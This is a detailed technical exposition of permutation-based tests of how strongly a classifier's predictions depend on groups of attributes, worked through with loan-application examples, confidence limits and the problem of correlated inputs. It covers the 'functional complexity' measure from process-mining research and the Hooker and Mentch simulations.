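The other two measures describe the shape of the function. Interaction strength is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that a sum of separate one-attribute effects does not reproduce. Main effect complexity is the average number of parameters needed to approximate those effects with straight lines.

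Lower values are better on all three measures, and Molnar and colleagues trade them off against accuracy. They searched for models that predict the quality of white wines, on a scale from 0 to 10, from 11 chemical properties. The most accurate model used all 11 and had an average error of 0.41 points. Among models that used at most seven properties, the most accurate was a tree that used four and had an average error of 0.59 points.

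### From any change to a share of changed labels

The first version for business processes dates from 2021. It still replaced one attribute at a time, but it no longer stopped at the question of whether anything changed. It counted the changed predictions over all cases and all attributes, and divided the total by the number of cases $n$ and by the explanation's parsimony $C$, its count of non-zero weights:

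$$U = \frac{1}{n\,C}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_i \neq \hat y_i^{(j)}\right]$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for case $i$, $\hat y_i^{(j)}$ is the prediction after only attribute $j$ has changed to a new value, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A low score meant a simpler model, as in 2019.

Dividing by the parsimony meant that the score didn't measure the model's complexity alone, because it also depended on the explanation. Suppose there are ten applications, and new values for the calls change six labels, new values for the fraud check change five and new amounts change four. If the explanation gives weight to all three attributes, the score is $15/(10 \times 3) = 0.5$. If it gives weight only to the calls, the score is $15/10 = 1.5$, even though the model is the same.

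But the second score can show that an explanation is incomplete. Each attribute can change each label at most once, so if only the attributes named in the explanation mattered, the total could not exceed $n \times C$ and the score could not exceed 1. A score above 1 proves that the model responds to an attribute the explanation left out. One of the models in the 2021 experiments had such a score. A score below 1 doesn't rule out an omission. For example, an explanation that names the calls and the fraud check but omits the amount would get $15/20 = 0.75$.

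An explanation can also be wrong in the opposite way, by crediting attributes that don't affect the model's output. The 2021 score is poorly suited to finding this error because it adds up the changes from all attributes, so the total can be large even when some of them have no effect.

### From single attributes to groups

In 2022, Stevens and De Smedt removed parsimony from the formula and replaced the values of all attributes in a group at once. They scored control-flow, case and event attributes separately. Each score lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the model, the data and the random replacements.

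Replacing a group of attributes together can reveal a dependence that replacing them one at a time misses. Suppose a model denies an application if staff have checked it for fraud or called about missing documents, and one application has had one fraud check and one call. Setting either count to 0 leaves the application denied because of the other, but setting both to 0 changes the label. A group's score is therefore not the sum or the average of its members' scores.

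The pseudocode in the 2023 revision amounts to six steps:

1. Copy the test data, which the model has not seen during training.
2. Take one column of the group and list the distinct values that occur in it.
3. For each row, strike the row's current value from the list and pick one of the remaining values at random.
4. Write the picked values into the copy, then repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other column in the group.
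5. Run the model on the original test data and on the copy.
6. Count the rows whose predicted labels differ, and divide by the number of rows.

The count in the last step is known as the Hamming distance between the two lists of labels. As a formula, the functional complexity of a group $G$ is

$$FC_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y(x_i) \neq \hat y(x_i^{*})\right]$$

The altered row $x_i^{*}$ equals $x_i$ in every column outside the group. In each column $k$ inside the group, its value is drawn uniformly at random from $V_k \setminus \{x_{ik}\}$, where $V_k$ is the set of distinct values in that column.

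The application from the first section has one "create application" step, two offers, one call about documents and no fraud check. Suppose that across the test data, the offers column contains the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, the calls column contains 0, 1 and 2, and the fraud column contains 0 and 1. To test control flow, the measure changes the number of offers from 2 to 0, 1 or 3, the number of calls from 1 to 0 or 2, and the fraud check from 0 to 1, the only other value. The amount, the purpose and the officers stay the same. If the model denied the application before and accepts it now, the row adds one to the count.

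Every application has exactly one "create application" step, so once the analyst removes the 1 from that column's list of values, the list is empty. The pseudocode doesn't specify what happens next. The obvious solution is to leave the column unchanged, but then the test can't detect whether the model would respond to a different value in it.

The formula compares labels, so the measure depends on the threshold that turns outputs into labels. Comparing outputs instead would count nearly every row as changed for any group that a logistic regression uses, because even a tiny coefficient changes the output. In process data each row is a prefix of a case, so an application with twenty events can count twenty times as much as an application with one.

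Chance has little effect on the score when the test set is large. The rows receive their new values independently, so with 1,000 rows and a score of 10%, the standard deviation between runs is at most about one percentage point. With 50 rows it could be over four points, so it would be better to average several runs.

The size of a group depends on the encoding. For one of the building-permit logs used by Stevens and De Smedt, the models that read tables had 266 control-flow columns and 35 case columns, while the neural networks had 1 control-flow attribute and 17 case attributes. Testing control flow therefore means replacing hundreds of values separately in each table row, but only one attribute for a neural network: the activity, which has its own value at each step. The pseudocode is written for table rows and doesn't specify whether a network should get a new random activity at every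 step or the whole sequence from another case. These interventions are quite different, so the score could depend on which one is used.

### The count that goes with the score

Stevens and De Smedt describe functional complexity as a measure of how strongly the explanations depend on a group. But the algorithm takes only the test data and the model as input, so what it measures is how strongly the predictions depend on the group. The explanation comes in separately, through parsimony, which they also split by group:

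$$C_G = \sum_{j \in G}\mathbf{1}\left[w_j \neq 0\right]$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of attribute $j$ in the explanation. The parsimony of the whole explanation is the sum of the counts for control-flow, case and event attributes.

Their text defines parsimony as the number of non-zero weights, but their printed formula counts only weights greater than zero. The two can differ for a logistic regression. Suppose the coefficients are 0.8 for calls, 0.3 for the amount and −1.2 for being an existing customer. The text's definition gives a count of 3, but the formula gives 2 because it leaves out being an existing customer, which has the largest coefficient in absolute value but makes a denial less likely. The two definitions agree for attention weights, which are always positive.

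A count of columns and a share of labels are on different scales, so an analyst can't subtract one from the other. Stevens and De Smedt also divide each count by the number of columns in the group, which allows comparisons between groups of different sizes. The extreme cases are the informative ones. If an explanation gives weight to every event attribute but the predictions stay the same when all of them change, the weights are in doubt. An explanation has left out something important if it gives no weight to a group and replacing that group's values changes most of the labels.

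This comparison reversed the meaning of a low score. In 2021, the ideal model had few attributes and depended on them as little as possible. In the later work, a low score warns readers not to treat the group as important, regardless of its weights in the explanation. Stevens and De Smedt now prefer a high score with a low attribute count, because the model then uses few but influential attributes. They still call functional complexity a measure of model complexity, which is confusing because a higher score is no longer worse.

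The later reading, that functional complexity measures whether the labels respond to a group, makes more sense. A model that accepts every application has a functional complexity of zero for every group, and so does a complicated network whose outputs all stay on one side of the threshold. Because both get the same score, functional complexity is a poor measure of simplicity.

### Why the replacement is not a shuffle

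In the replacement step, the printed algorithm draws from a list in which every distinct value appears once, however common it is in the data. Stevens and De Smedt call this step a permutation, but it isn't one, because a permutation leaves every value as common in the column as it was before.

Suppose 90% of applications have no calls about missing documents, 8% have one, 1% have two and 1% have seven. Three replacement rules lead to very different columns:

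| Calls | Before, and after a true shuffle | Different value, drawn in proportion to its frequency | Different value, drawn from the list of distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.6% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 8% | 72.2% | 30.7% |
| 2 | 1% | 9.1% | 33.0% |
| 7 | 1% | 9.1% | 33.0% |

Under the rule in the last column, a third of the applications suddenly have seven calls, and the average number of calls rises from 0.17 to about 3.3. In general, if a column has $K$ distinct values and a value has a share $p$ of the rows before the replacement, its expected share afterwards is

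$$\frac{1-p}{K-1}$$

The rule therefore makes rare values common and common values rare. If no value repeats, as with loan amounts recorded to the cent, then $p = 1/K$ and the expected share stays at $1/K$, so the rule does not distort the frequencies. The distortion is worst in columns where most rows have the same value. Encoded event logs contain many such columns because most activities are absent from most cases.

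This way of drawing values is older than the 2022 pseudocode. In their description of the 2019 procedure, Molnar and colleagues suggest taking a new value from other cases in the data that differs from the current one, which is the middle rule in the table. But a copy of their code, *R/feature_used.R* (2023), uses `setdiff` to remove the current value before picking a new one. According to R Documentation's *Set Operations*, this function discards duplicates, so the code draws from the distinct values, as in the last column.

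This hardly mattered for the 2019 measure, because one changed output is enough to count an attribute as used, and trying rare values more often can even help find one. It became a problem when the measure became the share of labels that change, which is an average over the replacements and so depends on how often each new value appears. If a model denies every application with seven calls, the share will be large under the last rule and small under a shuffle for the same model.

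The algorithm also treats each column separately, so the new values in a row may not fit together. A true shuffle has the same problem if the analyst shuffles one column at a time. Block permutation avoids this within the group by moving the group's values together from one case to another.

### Eight loan applications

A small example shows how much the rule can matter. A model denies a loan application if staff have checked it for fraud and accepts it otherwise. It ignores the loan's amount and purpose. Staff have checked two of the eight applications in the test data for fraud.

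| Application | Amount (€) | Car loan | Fraud check | Label | Fraud check after one shuffle | Label | Fraud check after a forced change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 1 | 0 | accepted | 1 | **denied** | 1 | **denied** |
| B | 8,000 | 0 | 0 | accepted | 0 | accepted | 1 | **denied** |
| C | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | denied | 0 | **accepted** | 0 | **accepted** |
| D | 12,000 | 0 | 0 | accepted | 0 | accepted | 1 | **denied** |
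| E | 15,000 | 1 | 0 | accepted | 0 | accepted | 1 | **denied** |
| F | 20,000 | 0 | 1 | denied | 1 | denied | 0 | **accepted** |
| G | 25,000 | 1 | 0 | accepted | 0 | accepted | 1 | **denied** |
| H | 40,000 | 0 | 0 | accepted | 0 | accepted | 1 | **denied** |

In this shuffle, the two fraud checks land on A and F. The labels of A and C change, so the score is 2 out of 8, or 25%. Other shuffles give other results. There are 28 ways to place two fraud checks among eight applications. One of them puts both back where they were and changes no labels, 12 put one back and change two labels, and 15 put neither back and change four. The average is

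$$\frac{1 \times 0 + 12 \times 2 + 15 \times 4}{28} = 3$$

or 37.5% of the eight labels. No single shuffle gives exactly that figure, and none can change more than half of the labels.

In the 2023 algorithm, each row of a column with only the values 0 and 1 has one alternative value, so every 0 becomes 1 and every 1 becomes 0. All eight labels change, and the score is always 100%.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The label changes 37.5% of the time when an application gets the fraud status of a randomly chosen application, which is often the same as its own, and 100% of the time when the fraud status itself changes. When a 0/1 attribute alone determines the label and has the value 1 in a share $p$ of the rows, shuffling gives an average score of $2p(1-p)$, while the forced change always gives 100%. If only 2% of applications had a fraud check, the shuffled score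 would fall to about 4%, even though the label would still depend entirely on that check. Scores from the two rules are therefore not comparable, and a published score is hard to interpret unless the rule is stated.

The score for the case attributes is 0 under both rules, because the model ignores the amount and the purpose, and replacing their values cannot change a label. Suppose an explanation gives the fraud check a weight of 0.6, the amount 0.3 and the purpose 0.1. Its parsimony is 1 for control flow and 2 for the case attributes. The score of 0 casts doubt on the weights of 0.3 and 0.1, and here the model's formula confirms that they are wrong about what the model uses.

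The 2022 pseudocode would have given a third result for the fraud check. It had an additional rule that left a column unchanged if only one alternative value was available. A 0/1 column only ever has one alternative value, so the fraud check would stay as it was and the score for control flow would be 0, the same as for a group that the model does not use. The rule would also exempt much of the rest of an encoded event log, including every column for a categorical case attribute and the count column of any activity that happens at most once per case. A model could base its predictions entirely on the loan's purpose and still score 0 for the case attributes.

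The 2023 pseudocode drops this rule. The same model and data can thus score 0% under the first printed version, 37.5% under a true shuffle and 100% under the second printed version. Reproducing a published score therefore requires knowing which rule the code applied. Stevens and De Smedt name a public repository for their code.

Some problems with 0/1 columns remain even without the exemption. In the joint loan from the previous section, the bank denies the application if exactly one of the two applicants has signed. A model that has learned this rule uses both signatures and nothing else. The 2023 algorithm flips both columns in every row. If one applicant had signed, now only the other has, and if both had signed, now neither has. The label stays the same in each case, so the score is 0 in every run. Shuffling the two columns separately would change about half the labels, because each signature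 would then sometimes change without the other.

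## What a low or a high score shows

Once the bank has chosen a replacement rule, it can compute a score for the officer columns. Even a score as low as 1% proves that the model uses these columns, but a score of 0% would not prove that it ignores them.

### One changed label, or none

As with single attributes, one changed label proves that the model uses the group on some possible input, though perhaps not a realistic one. This holds only if the model is deterministic, meaning that the same row always gives the same output.

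Language models that sample their answers and neural networks that randomly switch off some of their units are not deterministic. The bank can check whether its model is deterministic by running the unaltered test data twice and comparing the labels.

A changed label also proves that the model uses at least one column of the group in such a way that changing that column alone can change the label. If the analyst moves the columns to their new values one at a time, the label must change at some step, and only one column changes at that step. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (2026) therefore calls a group influential if it contains at least one variable that can change the function's value on its own.

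The analyst can find such a column quickly by giving the new values to only half of the changed columns. The resulting row's label must differ from that of at least one of the original and altered rows, which leaves a pair of rows with different labels that differ in half as many columns. Repeating this finds a column in at most nine rounds for a group of 266. *Partially Symmetric Functions are Efficiently Isomorphism-Testable* (2011) uses a similar binary search to test whether a function depends on at most $k$ of its inputs. That test is also one-sided. It always accepts a function that depends on at most $k$ inputs, but it rejects a function that is far from all such functions only with high probability.

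A score of zero would prove that the model does not use the group if the test had tried every combination of inputs. *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function* (Biswas and Sarkar, 2021) studies functions of 0/1 inputs, with every combination equally likely. For these functions, redrawing a set of inputs at random has zero probability of changing the result only if that set can never change it. But a test only estimates this probability from a sample, which can miss the combinations that would change the result. Twenty 0/1 columns have about a million combinations, and 266 have about $10^{80}$.

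Biswas and Sarkar also reject an older measure that flips all the inputs in a set at once, because it can be zero for a set that the function uses, as it is for the two signatures on the joint loan.

### Outputs that move without crossing the threshold

A large change in output adds nothing to the score unless the output crosses the threshold. Suppose new officers lower the output of a logistic regression from 0.97 to 0.60. The sum behind the output falls from about 3.5 to 0.4, almost nine tenths of the way to 0, where the label would change. For the same reason, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, object to tests of language models that count changed answers.

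In the extreme case, the model gives every application the same label. Suppose a model uses only the number of calls and outputs 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45 for four applications. The bank accepted the first two and denied the others, so the model ranks them perfectly and its AUC is 1. But no output exceeds 0.5, so the model labels all four "accepted". Shuffling the calls only redistributes the same four outputs, so no label changes and the score is 0% for the only attribute the model uses.

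This is most likely when one outcome is rare, and a high AUC doesn't rule it out. It is one possible reason for the near-zero scores that Stevens and De Smedt found for neural networks. The bank can guard against it by choosing a threshold at which the model denies about as many applications as the bank did. In the example, a threshold of 0.2 does this, and shuffling the calls then changes half of the labels on average.

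### How many cases are behind a zero

A score of zero may also be due to chance. If replacing the group changes the label with probability $p$ in each case, the chance of seeing no change in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit of roughly $3/n$ at 95% confidence. If none of 300 cases changes, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which is about 315 applications in the Dutch loan log.

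Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases of a suspected side effect in a trial doesn't show that the treatment never causes it, and recommends reporting the $3/n$ limit.

At $s = 0$, the usual formula for the standard error of a share, $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, gives 0, which would mean complete certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) discuss this problem for tests of language models in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. In their simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. For zero changes in 300 cases, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.3%. It is slightly wider than the interval from the $3/n$ rule because it also allows for error in the other direction.

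All these calculations assume independent cases, but rows of process data are often prefixes of the same process. If the 300 rows come from only 20 applications, and all prefixes of an application respond in the same way, the test has 20 independent observations and the upper limit rises from 1% to 14%.

Real data will usually fall between these extremes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect on reading tests for language models, where several questions share a passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large on one test and 1.10 times as large on another. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having a ninth of the data, so 300 rows would count as about 33 and the limit would rise to about 9%.

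Miller's correction doesn't work for a score of zero, because it uses the differences between each result and the mean, which are then all zero. The simplest solution is to pick one random prefix from each application and use the number of applications as $n$.

### Changed labels, changed outputs and errors

After replacing a group's values, an analyst can count the changed labels, average the absolute change in output, or measure the rise in error. These measures can give completely different results.

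Permutation importance can be zero even for the only attribute a model uses. Suppose the bank's staff toss a coin for every application and record the result. Half of the applications end in denial, regardless of the coin. A badly overfitted model predicts denial for heads and acceptance for tails, so half of its predictions are wrong. Shuffling the coin column changes the prediction for half of the applications. On average, half of these changes turn a right prediction wrong and the other half turn a wrong one right, so the error stays at 50% and the coin's permutation importance is zero.

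The table compares four models, each with a single 0/1 attribute that is 1 in half of the cases. In the last two models, the attribute always equals the true outcome, where 1 means a denial.

| Model | Output for 0 and for 1 | Changed labels | Average change in output | Rise in share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, outputs far apart | 0.10 and 0.90 | 50% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Coin toss, outputs close together | 0.49 and 0.51 | 50% | 0.01 | 0 |
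| True outcome, same label for both | 0.60 and 0.97 | 0% | 0.185 | 0 |
| True outcome, different labels | 0.10 and 0.90 | 50% | 0.40 | 50 points |

Only the change in output detects all four dependencies. In the third model no label changes, so the share of wrong labels stays the same, but the AUC falls from 1 to 0.5, so an analyst who measured error by AUC would detect the dependency.

Changes in output and in error do agree if the model has learned the true relationship. Let $Y$ be the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, and let $X^*$ be the row after the replacement. If $f(X)$ is the true probability of a denial given $X$, then

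$$\mathrm{E}[(Y - f(X^*))^2] - \mathrm{E}[(Y - f(X))^2] = \mathrm{E}[(f(X) - f(X^*))^2]$$

The left side is the rise in squared error, and the right side is the average squared change in output. The coin model does not meet the condition because the true probability of a denial is 0.5 for both heads and tails.

Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021) report in *MDA for random forests* that this quantity is twice the explained variance a model loses without the attribute, if the attributes are also independent. They also found that popular random forest packages compute permutation importance in three ways, which converge to different values as the data grow.

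For two labels, the absolute change in output equals the distance that Siegel and colleagues use instead of answer changes. Its weakness is that it treats a shift from 0.001 to 0.011 the same as one from 0.495 to 0.505, although only the second changes a decision.

The bank should count the labels that change if it wants to know whether a different officer would have led to a different decision, and measure error if it wants to know whether recording the officer makes predictions more accurate.

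When the test is used to check Shapley values or coefficients, it should measure changes in the model's outputs, because these attributions describe outputs. This matters even more with three or more outcomes. Suppose a model predicts whether an application ends in acceptance, denial or withdrawal, and repeated calls raise the scores for denial and withdrawal equally. The calls should then get a large attribution for denial, although removing them may not change which of those two outcomes has the higher score. For this reason, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) recommends testing an attribution by the change in the score of the class it explains. It shows that using accuracy can give the wrong result even for linear models.

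Counts of changed labels are still common. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, includes the share of predictions that change when the most important word is removed. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) compares such counts with measures based on probabilities.

### Why a score above 50% needs an explanation

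If the group is independent of the other attributes, a true shuffle can't be expected to give a functional complexity of 90%, even though such a score seems to indicate a very strong dependence.

Take one application and keep everything outside the group fixed. Let $p$ be the share of the group's value combinations in the data that would lead to a denial for this application. If the group is independent of the other attributes, the application's own combination is a random draw from the data. Block permutation replaces it with another random draw. The label changes if one of the two leads to a denial and the other to an acceptance, which has probability

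$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

The value of $2p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 50%. The expected score is the average of $2p(1-p)$ over all applications, so it can't exceed 50%. For example, if half the applications are for small loans, with $p = 0.1$, and half are for large ones, with $p = 0.6$, the expected score is the average of 18% and 48%, or 33%.

Biswas and Sarkar prove the same ceiling for their 0/1 functions. With $K$ possible labels instead of two, the ceiling is $1 - 1/K$, or two thirds for three labels.

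The ceiling is lower if the labels are unbalanced. Let $q$ be the share of applications that the model labels "denied". Under the same assumptions, the expected score is at most $2q(1-q)$. If the model denies 5% of applications, the ceiling is 9.5%, so a score of 8% is close to it. The same score would be small for a model that denies half of the applications.

A single shuffle can exceed the ceiling by chance, but not by much when the test set is large. With 1,000 independent cases, half of them denied, the score's standard deviation is about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 60% would have to come from something other than chance.

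A high score can result from dependence between groups of attributes. Suppose a bank has ten officers, each handling a different type of loan and the same number of applications. A model accepts an application if the officer matches the loan type and denies it otherwise. In the real data the officer always matches, so the model accepts every application. Shuffling the officers gives about nine in ten applications the wrong officer. The model denies these, so the score is about 90%. The model does use the officer, but its predictions change only for combinations of officer and loan type that never occur in the real data.

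The other possible cause is a replacement rule that isn't a true permutation, such as the forced change in the 2023 algorithm. Stevens and De Smedt report control-flow scores between 90% and 99% for five models on one building-permit log. At least one of the two causes must apply to these scores, so they don't mean that control flow accounts for more than 90% of what the models do.

### Controls

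The easiest control is to replace all groups at once. If the analyst moves whole rows, each application gets the label of another, and the average score is exactly $2q(1-q)$, which the analyst can compute from the labels alone. If the analyst replaces columns separately, there is no such formula, and the analyst has to run the model. In either case, if replacing everything changes few labels, a low score for one group is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

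One can also check the separate scores against the joint one. For independent inputs that are equally likely to be 0 or 1, Biswas and Sarkar prove that adding inputs to a set never lowers its score and that the score of two sets together never exceeds the sum of their scores. If two groups of such inputs score 20% and 5%, both together should score between 20% and 25%, apart from sampling error. A result outside that range suggests that the inputs are dependent, that their values are unbalanced, or that the test used a different replacement rule.

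To check that the test detects a group known to matter, an analyst can run it on a small function that denies every application with a fraud check. The 2022 pseudocode would have failed this control with a score of 0%. The analyst can also test a group that the model certainly doesn't use. In Stevens and De Smedt's results, the logistic regression for the same building-permit log gave no weight to event attributes, and its score for them was exactly 0.

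The bank can also add a column of random numbers to the table before training. If replacing these numbers changes 2% of the labels, the model has learned to use noise. A score of 2% for a real attribute is then evidence that the model uses the attribute, but not that the attribute is informative. For comparison with a large group, the noise should have as many columns as the group and similar values, as a copy of the group with its rows shuffled does. Adding noise requires training a new model, so this control tests the training method more than the bank's existing model.

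**Repeated draws.** Averaging over several draws removes only part of the uncertainty. Let $r$ be the probability that a random replacement changes a given case's label. With $n$ independent cases and $K$ independent draws for each, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(r) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[r(1-r)]}{K}\right)$$

More draws shrink the second term but not the first, which shrinks only with more cases. In Miller's example of the same formula, $r$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two draws reduce the variance by a third and four by half, but no number of draws can reduce it by more than two thirds.

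Captum's *Feature Permutation*, the documentation of a software tool for shuffling tests, describes a setting for the number of shuffles to average, which defaults to one. Even if the bank repeats the shuffle, it learns about only one trained model. Molnar and colleagues recommend training several models if the analyst wants conclusions that don't depend on chance variation in one training run.

### When a score contradicts an explanation

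For a deterministic model, a group's weight in an explanation of the whole model and its functional complexity can be combined as follows:

| Weight of the group | Score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Above zero | The explanation leaves out something the model uses |
| Zero | Zero | No contradiction found |
| Non-zero | Zero | The weight is doubtful; check the change in output |
| Non-zero | Above zero | The model uses the group, but the weight may still be too large or too small |

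Only the first combination is a proof, and even then the explanation could be right about realistic inputs if the changed labels all come from impossible combinations of attribute values.

Stevens and De Smedt built the measure to find the third combination, but that combination doesn't refute the explanation by itself. Suppose the average output is 0.60, one application has an output of 0.97, and its explanation gives the officer a Shapley value of 0.37. That value can be correct even if substituting any other officer would leave the label the same. The evidence against the weight is much stronger if the outputs also stay the same over many cases and draws.

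The first combination can never expose an explanation that gives weight to everything. Siegel and colleagues found this weakness in an existing test of language models' written explanations. The test inserts a random word into a question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. A model could pass every time by repeating the whole question as its explanation.

In experiments with the largest Llama 2 model, explanations for multiple-choice questions left out a decisive word 24% of the time, compared with 29% for a task about pairs of sentences. The multiple-choice explanations were more faithful by that measure, but they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words mattered. The correlation between a word's effect on the probabilities and its mention in the explanation was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the sentence pairs. Attention weights benefit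 in the same way in the table above, because they are positive for every group.

Even a reliable score for the whole model can't refute an explanation of a single case. Suppose a model uses the officer only for home improvement loans, which make up 2% of applications. The score for the officer can't exceed 2%, but an explanation that names the officer as the main reason for denying one of those loans may still be right. Similarly, a high score doesn't support an explanation that names the officer as a reason for the decision on a car loan.

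Other averages can hide even more, because opposite effects can cancel out. Molnar and colleagues simulated an attribute that raised the outcome by 6 per unit in half of the cases and lowered it by 6 per unit in the other half, and the curve of its average effect was almost flat. Changed labels can't cancel out, because a change in either direction adds one to the count, but a few affected cases can still go unnoticed among thousands of others.

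To test the explanation of one application, the bank has to replace that application's officer columns with those of, say, 200 others in turn, leaving the rest unchanged. If the label changes 60 times, substituting officer values from the bank's own files reverses this prediction 30% of the time. If the label never changes, the upper limit on that rate is about 1.5%. Captum's shuffling method can't do this with a single row, because it needs other rows to take values from.

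## Correlated inputs: impossible combinations and hidden reliance

When the bank gives one application the officer columns of 200 others, some of the new rows describe applications that couldn't exist. For example, an application with four steps might get an officer who handled nine steps. The result then depends partly on how the model labels these rows. The test can also miss the model's reliance on the officer, because the label may stay the same if other columns contain the same information as the officer columns.

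### Combinations that no real file contains

Suppose an early screening approves half of all applications and rejects the rest. The log records the result twice, once in the event attributes and once in the control flow, where only approved applications have an "approve screening" step. In the real data the two always agree. Shuffling only the control flow makes half of the applications contradictory. A quarter are rejected but have an approval step, and a quarter are approved but lack one.

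Here are four models that use only these two columns:

| Screening result | Approval step | Occurs in real files? | Accepts if result is "approved" | Accepts if step is present | Accepts if either holds | Accepts only if both hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approved | present | yes | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| rejected | absent | yes | denied | denied | denied | denied |
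| rejected | present | no | denied | accepted | accepted | denied |
| approved | absent | no | accepted | denied | accepted | denied |
| **Average score for control flow** | | | 0% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The models agree on the label for every real file, yet their scores for control flow range from 0% to 50%, entirely because of rows that never occur.

Aggregation encoding creates a similar link between control flow and event attributes in every row. Each step has one activity and one officer, so the activity counts and the officer counts both add up to the number of steps. If the four-step example application from the first section gets the control flow of a ten-step application, its activity counts add up to ten while its officer counts still add up to four. Any replacement from an application of a different length breaks the link, even if the analyst moves the whole control-flow group together.

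Replacing the columns of a group separately also breaks relations inside the group. Suppose the loan's purpose has ten equally common values, each with its own 0/1 column, so exactly one of the ten columns is 1 in every real row. If the analyst shuffles the columns separately, only about 39% of the new rows have exactly one purpose, while 35% have none and 26% have two or more. The forced change in the 2023 algorithm makes every altered row impossible, because it flips all ten columns and turns a car loan, for example, into a loan for the nine other purposes at once.

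Shuffling numeric columns separately can also produce impossible rows. An application's smallest offer can't exceed its largest, but if every application has two offers, drawn independently and evenly from the same range, shuffling the minimum and maximum columns separately puts the minimum above the maximum in one row out of six. Stevens and De Smedt also turn each event's timestamp into three numbers: the time since the previous event, since the start of the case and since midnight. Each number gets the usual five summary columns, for a total of fifteen. Shuffling these columns separately can produce an application that is only two days old but once waited three weeks between two steps.

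The problem also occurs outside event logs. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes data in which the density of a light pattern is calculated by a formula from three other attributes: its size, width and length. Shuffling the density alone produces records that contradict the formula. Similarly, shuffling pregnancy status in medical data produces records of pregnant men.

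Correlations don't reveal all such relations. If $x_1 = \sin\theta$ and $x_2 = \cos\theta$ for a random angle $\theta$, their correlation is zero, but every real case lies on a circle, and shuffling moves almost every case off it. Molnar and colleagues therefore recommend using at least one measure of dependence that also detects non-linear relations.

### The 2019 simulation

How much such rows distort a score depends on the model. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested this on simulated data, where they knew how much each attribute mattered. (Siyu Zhou joined them for a later version, published in 2021.) Their outcome was a weighted sum of ten attributes:

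$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0\,x_6 + 0.5\,x_7 + 0.8\,x_8 + 1.2\,x_9 + 1.5\,x_{10} + \varepsilon$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ had a standard deviation of only 0.1. Each attribute was spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all were independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation parameter was either 0 or 0.9. For each setting, Hooker and Mentch generated 50 data sets of 2,000 cases. They trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model on each data set, and ranked the attributes by permutation importance.

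A correct ranking puts $x_1$ and $x_2$ level with $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and below $x_9$ and $x_{10}$. With no correlation, all three kinds of model produced this ranking. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still did, but the random forests and neural networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above $x_9$, even though $x_9$ has a larger coefficient.

Hooker and Mentch also proved why the linear models were unaffected. Shuffling $x_j$ moves a linear model's output by the coefficient times the change in $x_j$, whatever the other attributes are. For a least-squares fit, the average rise in squared error is therefore

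$$PI_j = 2\hat\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the fitted coefficient. The variance of an attribute spread evenly between 0 and 1 is 1/12, so a coefficient of 1 gives an importance of about 0.17 and a coefficient of 1.5 gives 0.375. The correlation doesn't appear in the formula.

More data helped only partly. In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and varied both the correlation and the number of cases. In small samples, even a weak correlation made the two attributes look more important than $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. With thousands of cases, the effect of a weak correlation disappeared and that of a strong correlation shrank. With rank 1 as the least important, the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ implied a rank of 4, but under a strong correlation their average rank never fell below 5.

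The result is less certain for neural networks than for forests. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with different software. Their forests again overrated $x_1$ and $x_2$, but their neural networks gave the two attributes about the same importance as when all attributes were independent. Those networks had learned the formula almost perfectly, explaining about 99% of the variation in new data, compared with 85% for the forests. A flexible model that happens to find the true formula can extrapolate well, but an analyst with real data can't tell in advance whether the model has found it.

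### Why flexible models behave arbitrarily outside the data

Training reduces a model's errors on the training cases. A combination of attribute values that never occurs in those cases contributes no error, so training does not correct the model's output for it. That output is a by-product of how the model is built.

In a decision tree, the prediction for a row is the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf, the group that the row reaches after all the splits. Hooker and Mentch give an example with 200 training cases in which the outcome equals $x_1$ plus a little noise, so $x_2$ has no influence, but the two attributes have a correlation of 0.9. If both attributes are 0.9 in one case and a shuffle changes $x_2$ to 0.1, the true expected outcome is still 0.9. But there are no training cases near this new point, so the training cases in its leaf are farther away. Both attributes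 are high in those cases in some trees, which gives a prediction of about 0.9, and low in others, which gives about 0.1.

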